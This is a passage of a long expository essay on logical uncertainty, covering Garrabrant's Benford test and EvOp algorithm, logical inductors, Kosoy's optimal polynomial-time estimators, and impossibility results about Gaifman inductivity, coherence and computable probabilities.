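|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Heads | 11 | 2.75 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | Tails | 111 | 27.75 | 101 | 10 |
| 4 | Heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 101 | 1,010 |

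The best forecaster, who always answers 1/2, never has the lowest total error. After each coin, the gambler who guessed it right has won at least nine tenths of all bets so far, so that gambler's average error is at most about 0.1, while the best forecaster's is 0.25. A learner that copied whoever had the lowest total would switch to the gambler who had just been lucky. On the next coin, that gambler's expected error is 1/2 per prediction, twice the best forecaster's.

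A common goal in online learning is for average regret to approach 0. Regret is a forecaster's total error minus that of the best rival so far, and average regret is regret divided by the number of predictions. Here the forecaster who always answers 1/2 has an average regret of at least about 0.15 after every coin. No other forecaster can avoid the problem. Whoever gives heads an average probability of 1/2 or less falls far behind one gambler if the coin lands heads, and whoever gives it 1/2 or more falls far behind the other if it lands tails. To avoid both, a forecaster would have to give the side that lands an average probability above 1/2 on every coin, and with fair coins anyone will almost certainly fail infinitely often.

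One could give later predictions less weight. If the nth prediction has weight proportional to 1/n, every coin gets roughly the same total weight, and the gamblers lose their advantage. But this weighting works only if the clusters grow at about the rate they do here. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a second environment, in which the forecasters predict the kth coin 10^(10^k) times. Each coin's total weight is then about ten times that of the coin before, so the latest coin dominates the score again. Choosing new weights for each environment would be little better than telling the learner the answer in advance.

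These difficulties extend beyond coins. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a large physics simulation might contain many copies of the same chaotic subsystem. A forecaster who made extreme guesses about that subsystem could gain or lose a great deal at once.

### Counting each result once

The gamblers profit by placing many bets on a coin before anyone sees how it landed. Their advantage disappears if we compare forecasters only on an independent subsequence, in which each prediction is made after the previous one's result is known. Each coin then counts at most once. Compared with a forecaster who always answers 1/2, the gambler who always answers 1 does 0.25 better on each head and 0.75 worse on each tail, and so falls behind by an average of 0.25 per coin. After 100 coins the expected gap is 25, and luck typically changes it by only about 5.

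Garrabrant and colleagues build this idea into an algorithm called EvOp, which receives a list of forecasters and decides each day which one to copy. It does the following:

1. For each pair of forecasters, it finds the first day when their predictions differ by more than some margin, waits for the result, and then looks for the next such day.
2. It adds up the difference between their errors on those days only.
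3. It rates each forecaster by its worst comparison with any rival and copies the one whose worst comparison is least bad.

The rating also penalizes forecasters far down the list and gives each forecaster a head start against rivals far down it. This leaves only finitely many comparisons to check each day, even if the list is infinite.

Suppose some forecaster on the list makes the best possible predictions on a subsequence, given the information available, and the results all arrive eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that EvOp's predictions on that subsequence approach this forecaster's with probability 1, even if the forecaster isn't identified to EvOp in advance.

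The guarantee takes effect very slowly. Collecting 100 independent results in the coin example takes about 10^99 predictions. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the list contains good forecasters but no perfect one, and there is no reason to expect EvOp's probabilities for a claim and its negation to add up to 1. The proof is about random outcomes. Applying it to the digits of π requires a definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to forecasters with limited time, and Garrabrant and colleagues did not yet have a satisfactory one.

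### What logical inductors guarantee

Later in 2016, *Logical Induction* applied the idea of independent subsequences to sentences. Several of its theorems describe the record of a logical inductor, a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. These theorems all concern efficiently computable sequences of decidable sentences.

The theorem on recurring calibration concerns the days on which the inductor's probability lies between two numbers a and b. If there are infinitely many such days (counted with the gradual weights described above) and the frequency of truth on them converges, its limit lies between a and b. If the frequency doesn't converge, it still returns to that range, or arbitrarily close to it, infinitely often.

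This guarantee is weak for the clusters. Suppose the digits keep changing between odd and even. The share of true sentences then passes both 1/2 and 0.3 infinitely often, so answering 0.3 every day meets the requirement just as answering 1/2 does.

A related theorem, recurring unbiasedness, states that under any permitted weights, a logical inductor's bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and that if the bias converges, it converges to 0. If the weights select only the first sentence of each cluster, and half of the digits are even in the long run, the bias of always answering 0.3 converges to 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so a logical inductor cannot give that answer forever.

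Both theorems allow long periods of poor performance when the frequency of truth keeps changing. Unbiasedness from feedback is stricter, but it applies only when the weights select sentences spaced so far apart that a program can work out each one's truth value in about as many steps as the number of the next selected day. The bias must then converge to 0, even if the frequency of truth never settles. Otherwise, a trader could check earlier results before each bet and profit from the error.

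In the clusters sequence, this requires very long waits. After selecting a sentence from the fourth cluster, the test cannot select another until there has been time to compute the Ack(4,4)th digit of π. Unless someone finds a shortcut, that means waiting until about day 2^(2^(2^65536)). The theorem guarantees nothing about bias on the days in between.

The theorem on learning varied pseudorandom frequencies is also about those days. It uses the restricted tests described earlier, which may give only limited total weight to the sentences between day n and a day by which the nth sentence can be decided. If there are target probabilities p_1, p_2, p_3, ... such that the weighted average of p_i − t_i approaches 0 under every such test, then P_n(φ_n) − p_n also approaches 0.

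For the clusters, every target is 1/2 if nobody can predict the digits efficiently, so the inductor must assign a probability close to 1/2 on every late enough day, not just on average. The targets can also differ from day to day. For the claims about 7s, they alternate between 1/10 and 9/10, and a single application of the theorem covers the whole sequence. The targets can also depend on the inductor's own prices.

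The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback does not assume that the sentences are unpredictable, but it covers only averages over widely spaced days. The theorem about pseudorandom frequencies covers each late day if no permitted test can improve on the targets, but nobody has proved this condition for the digits of π.

### Average error over random questions

The theorems so far are about sequences with one sentence per day. Kosoy instead scores an estimator on a question drawn at random. The score uses the true answers, whether or not anyone ever learns them, so the definition does not depend on when feedback arrives.

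Kosoy begins with a bet about the number on a passing car's license plate, 7614829. A friend who is no better at arithmetic than you offers 10 to 1 that it is composite. By the prime number theorem, about 6.3% of numbers near this size are prime. You can see that this one is odd, which doubles the chance, and that it is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%). At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the chance that the number is prime is above 1 in 11. You would lose, because 7614829 is 271 × 28,099, but your reasoning was good.

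Kosoy sees a strong intuitive case for giving probabilities to claims like this one, which a computation of known length can settle. Kosoy finds it much less clear that probabilities are meaningful for sentences such as "There are no odd perfect numbers," which no amount of direct checking could confirm. (A perfect number, such as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3, equals the sum of its smaller divisors.)

The definition itself does not single out one kind of mathematical question. It takes any set of yes-or-no questions and, for each size k, a probability distribution over them. For example, draw a k-digit number x at random and ask whether the xth digit of π is a 7. An estimator P receives k and the question and must return a number in time polynomial in k. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

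expected squared error of P ≤ expected squared error of Q + ε(k),

where the expectation is over the random question of size k. The allowance ε(k) may depend on Q but must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such power. Kosoy also studies versions with larger allowances.

Whether an estimator is optimal depends on the computing power of the estimators it is compared with. The 24% is a good answer for someone doing mental arithmetic, but a program can test a k-digit number for primality in time polynomial in k. An optimal polynomial-time estimator must therefore assign probabilities close to 0 or 1 on almost all such questions.

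### From squared error to frequencies and bias

Squared error rewards matching the frequency. If a fraction p of the questions have the answer yes and an estimator always returns q, its expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part is unavoidable for an estimator that cannot tell the questions apart. The second part is 0 only when q = p.

For late digits of π, assume again that p is 0.1. Always answering 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Plain proof search with a default of 1/2 has an expected squared error of 0.09 + 0.4² = 0.25. The full search takes too long to qualify as an estimator here, but a version that checks only proofs of up to about log k characters runs in polynomial time and also answers 1/2. This version is not optimal, because its error is 0.16 higher than that of the constant 0.1 at every size.

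Squared error can favor unfounded certainty over caution. An estimator that always answers 0, and so is certain that none of the digits is a 7, has an error of 0.10, compared with 0.25 for one that always answers 1/2. Kosoy acknowledges that an optimal estimator may return exactly 0 or 1 when the answer is not certain. A logarithmic score would prevent this by giving an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong, but Kosoy sets it aside because it creates other difficulties.

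Minimizing squared error also limits bias. Suppose a quick test selects a fraction α of the questions, and P's answers on them are too high by b on average. A rival can copy P and subtract b from its answers on the selected questions, which lowers the expected squared error by αb². If P is optimal, this improvement is at most the allowance ε, so b is at most √(ε/α). For plain proof search, α is 1 and b is 0.4, so the improvement is the 0.16 found above.

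An optimal estimator P is well calibrated on a given range of probabilities if its answers to a large enough share of the questions lie in that range. This follows from taking the selected questions to be those where P's answer lies in the range. Kosoy proves the result for estimators that may use a sufficiently long advice string, which can depend on the size k but not on the question.

The converse also holds. For any rival Q, the average squared error of Q minus that of P equals the average of (Q − P)² plus twice the average of (Q − P)(P − t), where t is the true answer. The first average is never negative. The second is P's bias under the weights Q − P, where weights may be negative. If P has no noticeable bias under any efficient choice of weights, then Q can't have a noticeably lower error than P. Having no detectable bias is therefore nearly the same requirement as having the lowest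 achievable squared error.

This connection also gives optimal estimators some of the coherence that earlier standards required directly. Suppose two questions can't both have the answer "yes", as with "the xth digit is a 7" and "the xth digit is an 8". If the estimator for each question has no detectable bias, the sum of the two estimators has no detectable bias on "the xth digit is a 7 or an 8", because the biases add. Kosoy proves similar results for conditional probabilities and for products of independent questions.

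### When an optimal estimator exists

An estimator is optimal if no efficient program does better, which is hard to prove for a particular estimator. Kosoy gives an example based on cryptography. It uses a one-way function f, which is easy to compute but hard to invert, and also requires f to give different outputs for different inputs. Given f(x) and y, where x and y are random strings of k bits, the question is whether x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of places. For x = 1011 and y = 1101, there are two such places, so the answer is no.

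The value f(x) determines the answer, because only one x produces it. But a theorem from cryptography implies that no efficient program can guess the answer correctly noticeably more than half the time. An efficient estimator with a squared error noticeably below 1/4 would give us such a program, so always answering 1/2 is optimal. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

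Kosoy also proves two general existence theorems, both with a looser allowance for excess error. Roughly, the estimator has a separate limit on its computing time, and its excess error must be small for most values of that limit. This is achievable because squared error can't fall below 0, so it can't keep dropping noticeably each time the limit increases.

The first theorem covers every set of yes-or-no questions, even uncomputable ones, if the estimator may use advice whose length grows logarithmically with question size. The advice is the best short program for questions of that size. Finding it may take an extreme amount of computation or be impossible, so the theorem shows that good answers exist but not how to obtain them.

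The second theorem applies when a program can efficiently generate random questions together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The estimator generates many such examples, tries every short program on them, and uses the program with the lowest squared error. The estimator needs no advice if the generator needs none. The cryptographic questions qualify because a program can choose x and y first, then compute f(x) and the answer. It is not clear that late digits of π qualify, because nobody knows how to pick a random late position and obtain its digit efficiently.

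Without advice, some sets of questions have no optimal estimator. For example, suppose the question for size k is a random sentence from the kth cluster. All sentences in that cluster have the same truth value, so one of the two gamblers, always 1 or always 0, makes no error. An optimal estimator's error can be at most negligibly larger than either gambler's at every size, so the estimator must be nearly perfect. If no efficient program can predict the digits, no estimator can do this. Kosoy uses the same argument for any questions whose answers depend only on k.

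Therefore, when each cluster has its own size k, 1/2 is not optimal under Kosoy's definition, even though a logical inductor approaches 1/2 on the clusters. This seems to be a flaw in using the definition this way, since nobody could know in advance which gambler will be right about a given cluster. A distribution that first picks one of a great many clusters with equal probability can avoid the problem, because each gambler is then wrong about half the time and 1/2 can be optimal again. Whether a probability is optimal for a sentence thus depends partly on the choice of distribution.

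The Benford test pairs each time limit with a single sentence. If the distribution for size k likewise consisted of one sentence, that sentence's truth value would depend only on k, and the argument about gamblers would apply.

When each size has many sentences, the two standards agree on the frequency but differ in what they require of individual sentences. The generalized Benford test requires the probabilities to approach p on every late member of an irreducible pattern, a class of sentences in which no quick test finds a frequency other than p. An optimal estimator (*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*; journal version, Kosoy and Appel 2020) may answer 0.99 for one late digit of π among the roughly 10^k possible positions, since this adds only about 10^(−k) to its expected error. But it must use any efficiently computable clue that noticeably lowers its average error, even if the remaining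 variation is not random, while the Benford test sets no probabilities for sentences outside irreducible patterns.

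## Which reasonable demands cannot all be met?

Most of the guarantees described so far concern decidable sentences, which a long enough computation would settle. But a general claim can be true and checkable in every case, yet have no proof. An example is "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which amounts to the claim about numbers "for every x, x does not encode a proof of 0=1". A program can check any particular x by decoding it, so Peano arithmetic proves every instance, but by Gödel's theorem it does not prove the general claim.

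Gaifman inductivity is the demand that belief in "for every x, ψ(x)" approach certainty as all its instances are confirmed. Plain proof search proves more and more instances, but the probability it assigns to the general claim stays at the default d forever. Setting d to 1 would satisfy the demand in this case, but the program would then also assign probability 1 to the claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

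### Why examples should count

For coherent probabilities, the demand follows from an equation that Haim Gaifman introduced in 1964:

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = the limit of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and ... and ψ(n)) as n grows.

If every instance is a theorem, each probability on the right is 1, so the general claim must also have probability 1.

The equation is natural if we think of the world as a list of individuals. "All swans are white" then means only that the first swan is white, the second is white, and so on. Mercier and colleagues note that even someone who believes in individuals beyond the list can accept this picture, on the grounds that inductive reasoning only has to deal with the things we will come across.

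The equation also determines how much someone can learn from examples. Suppose a biologist gives a general claim a probability of 0.2, and her probability that the first n instances are all true falls towards 0.25 as n grows. After n true instances, her confidence in the claim should be 0.2 divided by that probability. It rises with each success but never passes 0.2/0.25, or 0.8, because she has given the remaining 0.05 to the possibility that the claim is false although every instance on her list is true. No example can rule out that possibility. Gaifman's equation gives it zero probability, so the probability of the instances falls to 0.2 and her confidence approaches 1.

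In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) prove that confidence approaches 1 in this way exactly when the equation holds for the claim and the claim's initial probability is above 0. They also prove that a single assignment of probabilities can do this for every general claim that is true in a separating model, which is roughly a model where every false general claim has a counterexample that the language can name.

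Their construction starts with a list of all the sentences that are true in some separating model, and one such model is chosen for each sentence. The ith model gets weight 1/(i(i+1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Every sentence on the list therefore starts with a probability above 0, and examples can confirm it.

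This proves that such probabilities exist but gives no way to calculate them. If the language includes arithmetic, no program can tell which sentences belong on the list. Garrabrant and colleagues report that the proposal does not even have a computable approximation, which would be a program whose answers approach the right values over time.

### Certainty without proof

No coherent reasoner over Peano arithmetic can satisfy both Gaifman's equation and non-dogmatism, even with unlimited computing power. Non-dogmatism requires the limiting probability of an unproved sentence to be below 1, but Gaifman's equation requires it to be exactly 1 for "Peano arithmetic is consistent".

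There is a good argument for each demand. Examples should count as evidence, but Garrabrant and colleagues also find it worrying when a reasoner holds an extreme belief about mathematics without a proof. If a reasoner learns by Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of 0.

Hutter and colleagues recognize the conflict and settle for a weaker form of non-dogmatism, which requires a positive probability only for sentences that are true in some separating model. "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is true in some models of Peano arithmetic, but the supposed proof of 0=1 in such a model is an extra "number" larger than 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary numbers, and no numeral names it. These models are therefore not separating, so the weaker rule allows the sentence a probability of 0.

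### A program that defeats the reasoner

A harder conflict appears once we ask for probabilities that a program can approach. Consider a reasoner that meets three demands:

1. A program computes P_n(φ) for every sentence φ and day n, and these values approach a limit P_∞(φ).
2. The limits are coherent over Peano arithmetic.
3. The limits satisfy Gaifman's equation for every ψ, however complicated.

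Logicians classify sentences by how their "for every" and "there is" clauses alternate. Two classes matter here:

| Class | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Π1 | For every x, ψ(x), where a program can check each case | This program never halts |
| Π2 | For every x there is a y such that ψ(x, y), where a program can check each pair | This program halts on every input |

The example in the last row has this form because it means that for every input x there is a number of steps y after which the program has halted.

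A program can get every Π1 sentence right in the limit. It answers 1 until it finds a counterexample and 0 from then on, so it changes its mind at most once. The three demands together would require the same success with Π2 sentences, by the following argument:

- If some y works for a given x, Peano arithmetic can prove "there is a y such that ψ(x, y)" by checking that y. The sentence gets probability 1.
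- If no y works for that x, then "for every y, not ψ(x, y)" is true and all its instances are theorems. Gaifman's equation gives it probability 1, so "there is a y such that ψ(x, y)" gets 0.
- The limits are therefore correct for each separate x. If a y exists for every x, all the instances have probability 1, and a further use of Gaifman's equation gives the Π2 sentence probability 1. If a y is missing for some x, coherence gives the Π2 sentence probability 0.

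No program can achieve this. Let E be a program that takes a number m, searches for a day n, no earlier than m, on which the reasoner's probability for "E halts on every input" is below 1/2, and halts if it finds one. E can refer to itself by the same standard construction as in the earlier examples.

If E halts on every input, the reasoner's probability for the sentence "E halts on every input" approaches 1, so after some day it is never below 1/2. But then E runs forever on any input m later than that day, which is a contradiction. If E fails to halt on some input, the probability approaches 0, so after every m there is a day when it is below 1/2. But then E halts on every input, which is again a contradiction. So no reasoner meets all three demands.

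### One use of the condition is already too much

One could weaken the requirement and ask only for confidence in true Π1 sentences. Will Sawin and Abram Demski examined this option at a workshop in July 2013. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announces their result that if the probabilities of true Π1 sentences converge to 1 and some plausible coherence properties hold, then some short true Π2 sentences must have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

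This argument is stronger than the one about E because it uses inductivity only for the simplest general claims and shows that the resulting mistake is disbelief in something true.

A small change to E shows how this can happen when the limits are fully coherent. Let F be a program that takes a positive integer m and searches for a day n ≥ m on which the probability of "F halts on every input" is below 1/m. F halts if it finds such a day.

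Suppose that F ran forever on some input m. Then "F never halts on m" would be a true Π1 sentence, so its probability would approach 1. By coherence, the probability of "F halts on every input" would approach 0. That probability would fall below 1/m on some day after m, so F would halt on m, which is a contradiction. So "F halts on every input" is true. But F halts on m only because it finds a day, no earlier than m, when the probability of that sentence is below 1/m. Since this happens for every m, the limiting probability of the true sentence is 0.

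F needs to be only a little longer than the reasoner's own program, so the sentence that the reasoner gets wrong is fairly ordinary and of manageable length. For each particular m, Peano arithmetic proves that F halts on m, so the reasoner becomes certain of it. Yet the rule that was supposed to make the reasoner learn from examples also leads it to become certain that F runs forever on some input.

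### From two steps to all of arithmetic

Mercier and colleagues extend the conflict to arithmetical sentences of every complexity. They start from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's two constraints on a formal theory of inductive reasoning, that its language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses and that its probabilities should be in some sense accessible. They take the language to include arithmetic and treat computability as the best kind of access.

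The framework they examine comes from Gaifman and Marc Snir (1982). It makes three assumptions:

- A sentence that is true in every permitted model has probability 1.
- If two sentences are never true together in a permitted model, the probability that at least one of them is true is the sum of their probabilities.
- Gaifman's equation holds.

Gaifman and Snir permit only models that contain the ordinary whole numbers and nothing else, so every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. They add "empirical" predicates for facts about the world, and only sentences with these predicates can be uncertain. Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one could, another formula would pick out the arithmetical sentences with probability 1, which are exactly the true ones, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that.

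The paper proves that permitting every model of Peano arithmetic, including those with extra numbers, does not avoid this problem as long as Gaifman's equation is kept. The argument about Π2 sentences used the equation once for "for every y" and once for "for every x". Repeating that step gives the right answer for sentences with three alternating clauses, then four, and so on. Every true arithmetical sentence therefore gets probability 1 and every false one gets probability 0, so Tarski's theorem applies again.

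Dropping the equation while still restricting models to the ordinary numbers does not work either. If the permitted models all contain the same list of named individuals, the equation follows from the other two assumptions. A general claim fails in such a model only if a named individual is a counterexample, so its instances determine its probability. Getting more accessible probabilities therefore requires giving up both the equation and the restriction.

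Gaifman's equation effectively removes all doubt about arithmetic, including the doubt that coherence alone allows about independent sentences. It restricts probabilities for claims about swans' colors much less, because the axioms don't settle those colors.

Gaifman and Snir knew about the problem and proposed requiring definable probabilities only for simple sentences about empirical facts, since those probabilities determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of including arithmetic, because the definable part then covers hardly any of the complex hypotheses the language was supposed to express.

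### What remains without the equation

Coherence requires probability 1 only for sentences that Peano arithmetic proves, and the addition rule only for sentences that it proves incompatible. A program can approach probabilities that meet these weaker requirements. The paper's method goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one unless Peano arithmetic and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1. A program cannot establish at any stage that no refutation exists, but it can revise its guesses as it finds refutations, and its guess about each sentence is eventually right.

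All these probabilities are 0 or 1, so no evidence can change them. To allow learning, Mercier and colleagues average several such collections, each built from different assumptions about the empirical facts. Demski builds theories from randomly drawn sentences, which gives another example of coherent probabilities that a program can approach.

The paper also proves that nothing much better is possible. As we have seen, no program can compute coherent probabilities over Peano arithmetic. Nor can a program give estimates that only ever rise towards the right values, because an estimate above 0 would show that a probability is positive. We could then go through all sentences and, for each φ, keep either φ or "not φ", always choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything kept so far. A program could therefore list the members of a consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic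 and decides every sentence, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem.

Mercier and colleagues conclude that probabilities which a program can only approach are of no use to finite beings. There is no guarantee about how fast the error shrinks, which statisticians usually have when they rely on large samples, and no way to tell whether the current value is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues call for a middle ground, perhaps one in which a reasoner has to believe B only after learning both A and "A implies B". This is close to the condition Garber placed on his atomic implications.

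Their theorems apply to the limits P_∞ of a logical inductor, which are coherent and therefore impossible to compute, but not to its prices on a particular day, which a program computes and which need not be coherent. Logical inductors are thus already an attempt at the middle ground, but there is no useful bound on how long their prices take to become good.

### Random-looking sequences with gaps

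Undecidable sentences also limit what a reasoner can learn from frequencies. For sequences that include them, the test in *Benford Test with Gaps* requires only that the probabilities approach a range. If each sentence looks like a random draw that gives a theorem with probability p and a refutable sentence with probability q, the range runs from p, the value if every undecidable sentence is counted as false, to 1 − q, the value if they are all counted as true.

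No reasoner can always reach the stricter target of p/(p + q), the share of true sentences among the decidable ones. Garrabrant proves this by constructing a sequence that depends on the reasoner's own answers.

In the sequence, a slow computation sorts the numbers into three equal classes in a way that the reasoner can't predict. The sentences for one class are theorems and those for another are refutable. For each n in the remaining class, the sentence is "U_n, or the reasoner gives members of this sequence a probability below 3/5 at least n times". U_n is an undecidable sentence, chosen so that the whole sentence is undecidable whenever the part about the reasoner is false. There are two possibilities:

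- The reasoner goes below 3/5 only finitely often. The part about the reasoner is then true for only finitely many n, so almost all of the remaining class is undecidable. The target is 1/2, and a reasoner that approached it would go below 3/5 infinitely often.
- The reasoner goes below 3/5 infinitely often. The part about the reasoner is then true for every n, and running the reasoner for long enough proves it. The whole remaining class consists of theorems, so two thirds of the sequence is true and the target is 2/3. A reasoner that approached 2/3 would go below 3/5 only finitely often.

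The post attaches the clause about the reasoner to every sentence, which would turn the refutable sentences into theorems as well. Its frequencies of 2/3 true and 1/3 false require attaching the clause only to the undecidable sentences.

A reasoner can still pass the weaker test by always answering 2/3. Its answer then never goes below 3/5, the remaining class stays undecidable, and 2/3 is at the upper end of the permitted range. So a reasoner may be able to respect the known frequencies of theorems and refutable sentences, but it can't in general work out how often decidable sentences alone are true, because its own answers can affect which sentences are decidable.

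Garrabrant's methods for the Benford test relied on stopping the count at the first unsettled sentence. He became interested in gaps because he suspected that this rule kept the algorithms from being coherent.

### Which demand should go?

If we give up computable approximation, we can keep both Gaifman inductivity and coherence, as Hutter and colleagues do. Their probabilities may be useful for describing ideal learning from examples. But the subject began with reasoners who lack the time to find proofs, and an ideal that no program can approach even with unlimited time gives them little guidance. Garrabrant and colleagues regard computability as the minimum requirement for any method that could be practical.

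Giving up coherence is easy but achieves little. A reasoner that uses plain proof search with a default probability of 1 becomes certain of every general claim whose instances are all theorems, but only because it is certain of everything it has not refuted. Restricting inductivity to Π1 sentences keeps more of its appeal, but the program F shows that a reasoner satisfying both this weaker demand and coherence must become certain that some true sentences are false.

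The remaining option, which logical inductors take, is to give up inductivity. A logical inductor's probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" might then settle at 0.6, no matter how many proofs it checks without finding a contradiction. Conditioning the limiting probabilities on further instances would not raise this probability, because every instance already has probability 1. Most mathematicians are far more confident than 0.6, and the criterion does not justify their greater confidence.

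A defender can reasonably reply, however, that a logical inductor still learns not to expect a contradiction within f(n) steps, however fast the computable function f grows. It remains uncertain only about whether an endless search would find one. Someone with other grounds for believing that Peano arithmetic is consistent can add that sentence to the theory as an axiom. The inductor will then become certain of it, but the consistency of the enlarged theory will still be open.

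Logical inductors also make a mistake about programs like F, though it seems milder than complete confidence in a falsehood. If the F built for a logical inductor halted on every input, the sentence "F halts on every input" would be true but its probability would approach 0, which non-dogmatism rules out. So this F must run forever on some input m, and from day m onwards the inductor gives that false sentence a probability of at least 1/m.

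### Truth and provability

Kosoy's doubts about odd perfect numbers raise the question of whether all these sentences need the same kind of probability. A known procedure would settle the first digit of an enormous number, but perhaps none is guaranteed to settle the twin prime conjecture. If the conjecture is independent, it could be true but unprovable, and a bet on its truth might never pay out.

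This distinction weakens the case for using one set of probabilities for both purposes. For a single independent sentence, the logical induction criterion requires little more than that its probability converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1. A logical inductor also gets all its evidence about mathematics from the proofs of one theory, whereas people may have other reasons to think an axiom or a conjecture true.

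Practical questions are often decidable. An eavesdropper with an encrypted message could try every key, given enough time. Standard axioms might not settle whether any efficient method can break a cipher, but a user of the cipher mainly needs to know whether some program of limited size can break messages of the length people send. An enormous but finite computation could answer that.

It might therefore be enough to give probabilities only to sentences that a known procedure can settle. A defender of logical induction can add this restriction by opening the market in a sentence only after the deductive process has proved that the sentence is decidable. This change alone does not make the prices improve any sooner. But the narrower task might make it possible to design a reasoner with a known rate of improvement, which is impossible in general when every sentence gets a price.

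General claims would still be useful to such a reasoner. For example, anyone who knows that n objects can be arranged in n! ways can find the number of arrangements of 100 objects with a short multiplication instead of a count. A count could confirm the formula for each particular n, so those instances would remain in the market even if the general claim did not.

The boundary is less clear for sentences such as "there is an odd perfect number". One example would prove the sentence, but if it is false, there may be no refutation. The market in it might never open, even though someone could find an example tomorrow.

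## What do standards about infinity say about one probability today?

After Garrabrant introduced his approach in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* in 2015, a reader asked whether it gave probabilities only to infinite sequences and not to their individual members. His programs do give a number to each sentence on each day, but the Benford test, inductive coherence and the logical induction criterion all depend on how those numbers behave as the number of days goes to infinity. Someone with one probability for one conjecture today may learn nothing from these standards.

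### A ruined day

Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem called closure under finite perturbations. If two reasoners' probabilities differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. We can therefore take a logical inductor and set all its probabilities on day 23 to 0, even the one for 1+1=2, and it will still be a logical inductor.

To see why, suppose that some trader exploited the ruined prices. A second trader could make no trades for the first 23 days and copy the first trader from day 24. Wherever the first trader's instructions refer to a price on day 23, the second would use 0. Their net worths would differ only by what the first trader gained or lost in the first 23 days, which is a limited amount. The second trader would therefore exploit the original prices, which no efficient trader can do.

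The same argument works if we replace the probabilities from the first billion days with bad ones. Garrabrant and colleagues accept that a logical inductor may sometimes be certain of a claim without grounds, for example that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. They prove only that it eventually corrects such errors.

The logical induction criterion is still stricter than coherence in the limit, which allows each sentence's probability to be wrong for a different finite time, so that P_n(φ_n) can be wrong every day. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy "1+1=2" for nothing on each of those days and make unlimited profit without risk, which the criterion forbids.

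Even if the program Garrabrant and colleagues constructed does not set its prices arbitrarily, those prices depend on the order in which it lists the traders. Only the first 23 traders have joined by day 23, so a different order gives a different logical inductor, with different prices that day. If the trader that would profit from some mistake is number 10^30 on the list, the mistake may last until day 10^30.

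### How long must one wait?

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for their program, because it depends heavily on how the program lists traders and candidate prices. They expect that, for logical inductors in general, more computation each day makes the prices settle in fewer days, but they leave the size of this trade-off as an open problem.

They do prove that no program can compute how long to wait, which was already true of plain proof search. Suppose that a program could take any sentence φ and any margin, and compute a day after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. We could then run two searches at once:

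- One search looks for a proof of φ.
- The other goes through the margins 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, looking for a day after the computed one when the price of φ is still at least that far below $1.

If φ is a theorem, only the search for a proof can succeed. Logical inductors are non-dogmatic, so if φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1 and the other search succeeds. Together, the two searches would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do for a theory like Peano arithmetic.

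So we can't infer from a price of $0.9999 on day 1,000,000 that a sentence is a theorem, or even that the theory doesn't refute it. The result is about all sentences together, so useful bounds may still be possible for narrower classes, such as claims about digits. The theorems also set no limit on how late good probabilities arrive on the diagonal.

Another theorem, persistence of knowledge, makes the choice of day less important. Suppose that a logical inductor's final probabilities for φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... approach a sequence of targets that a program can compute efficiently. Then, for all large enough n, its price for φ_n is close to the target on day n and on every later day.

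### One sentence in many sequences

To apply any of these theorems to a single sentence, we have to choose a sequence that contains it, and there are many. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example "prg(32) = 17", the claim that the program prg outputs 17 when its input is 32. Suppose prg always outputs a whole number, and one output in 20 is 17, with no pattern that a quick test could find.

| Sequence | Position of "prg(32) = 17" | What P_n(φ_n) must approach |
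|---|---|---|
| prg(1) = 17, prg(2) = 17, prg(3) = 17, ... | 32nd | 0.05 |
| prg(32) = 1, prg(32) = 2, prg(32) = 3, ... | 17th | 0, because prg(32) has only one value |
| prg(32) = 17, repeated forever | Every position | 1 or 0, whichever is correct |

Each of these requirements concerns only the limit, so they don't conflict, and none of them determines the probability on day 17 or day 32.

Garrabrant and colleagues use sequences because they relate a sentence to many others. For example, "prg(32) = 17" and "prg(32) > 32" cannot both be true, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 1. A good reasoner has to do well on every such sequence, so its probability for "prg(32) = 17" has to fit many patterns at once. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that the reasoner will then have reasonable beliefs about prg before it has time to run prg on 32.

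This is a good reason to expect sensible prices from a logical inductor that has already learned many patterns, but there is no day by which it has learned them all. The prices on any day M come from a program that halts, so the earlier trick with program D gives us a decidable sentence whose price that day is on the wrong side of 1/2. We can put this sentence in position M of a list that otherwise repeats "1+1=2". The list is an efficiently computable sequence, and the inductor makes a bad mistake about its Mth sentence on day M, however late M is.

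Someone who cares about one sentence can't speed things up by focusing the program on it. Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to steer their program towards facts that bear on, for example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They suggest building a simpler version for a limited subject, with traders that run in linear time, and testing how well it works. Its record would then be evidence about its next answer, as a human forecaster's record is.

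### Judging an estimate by its arguments

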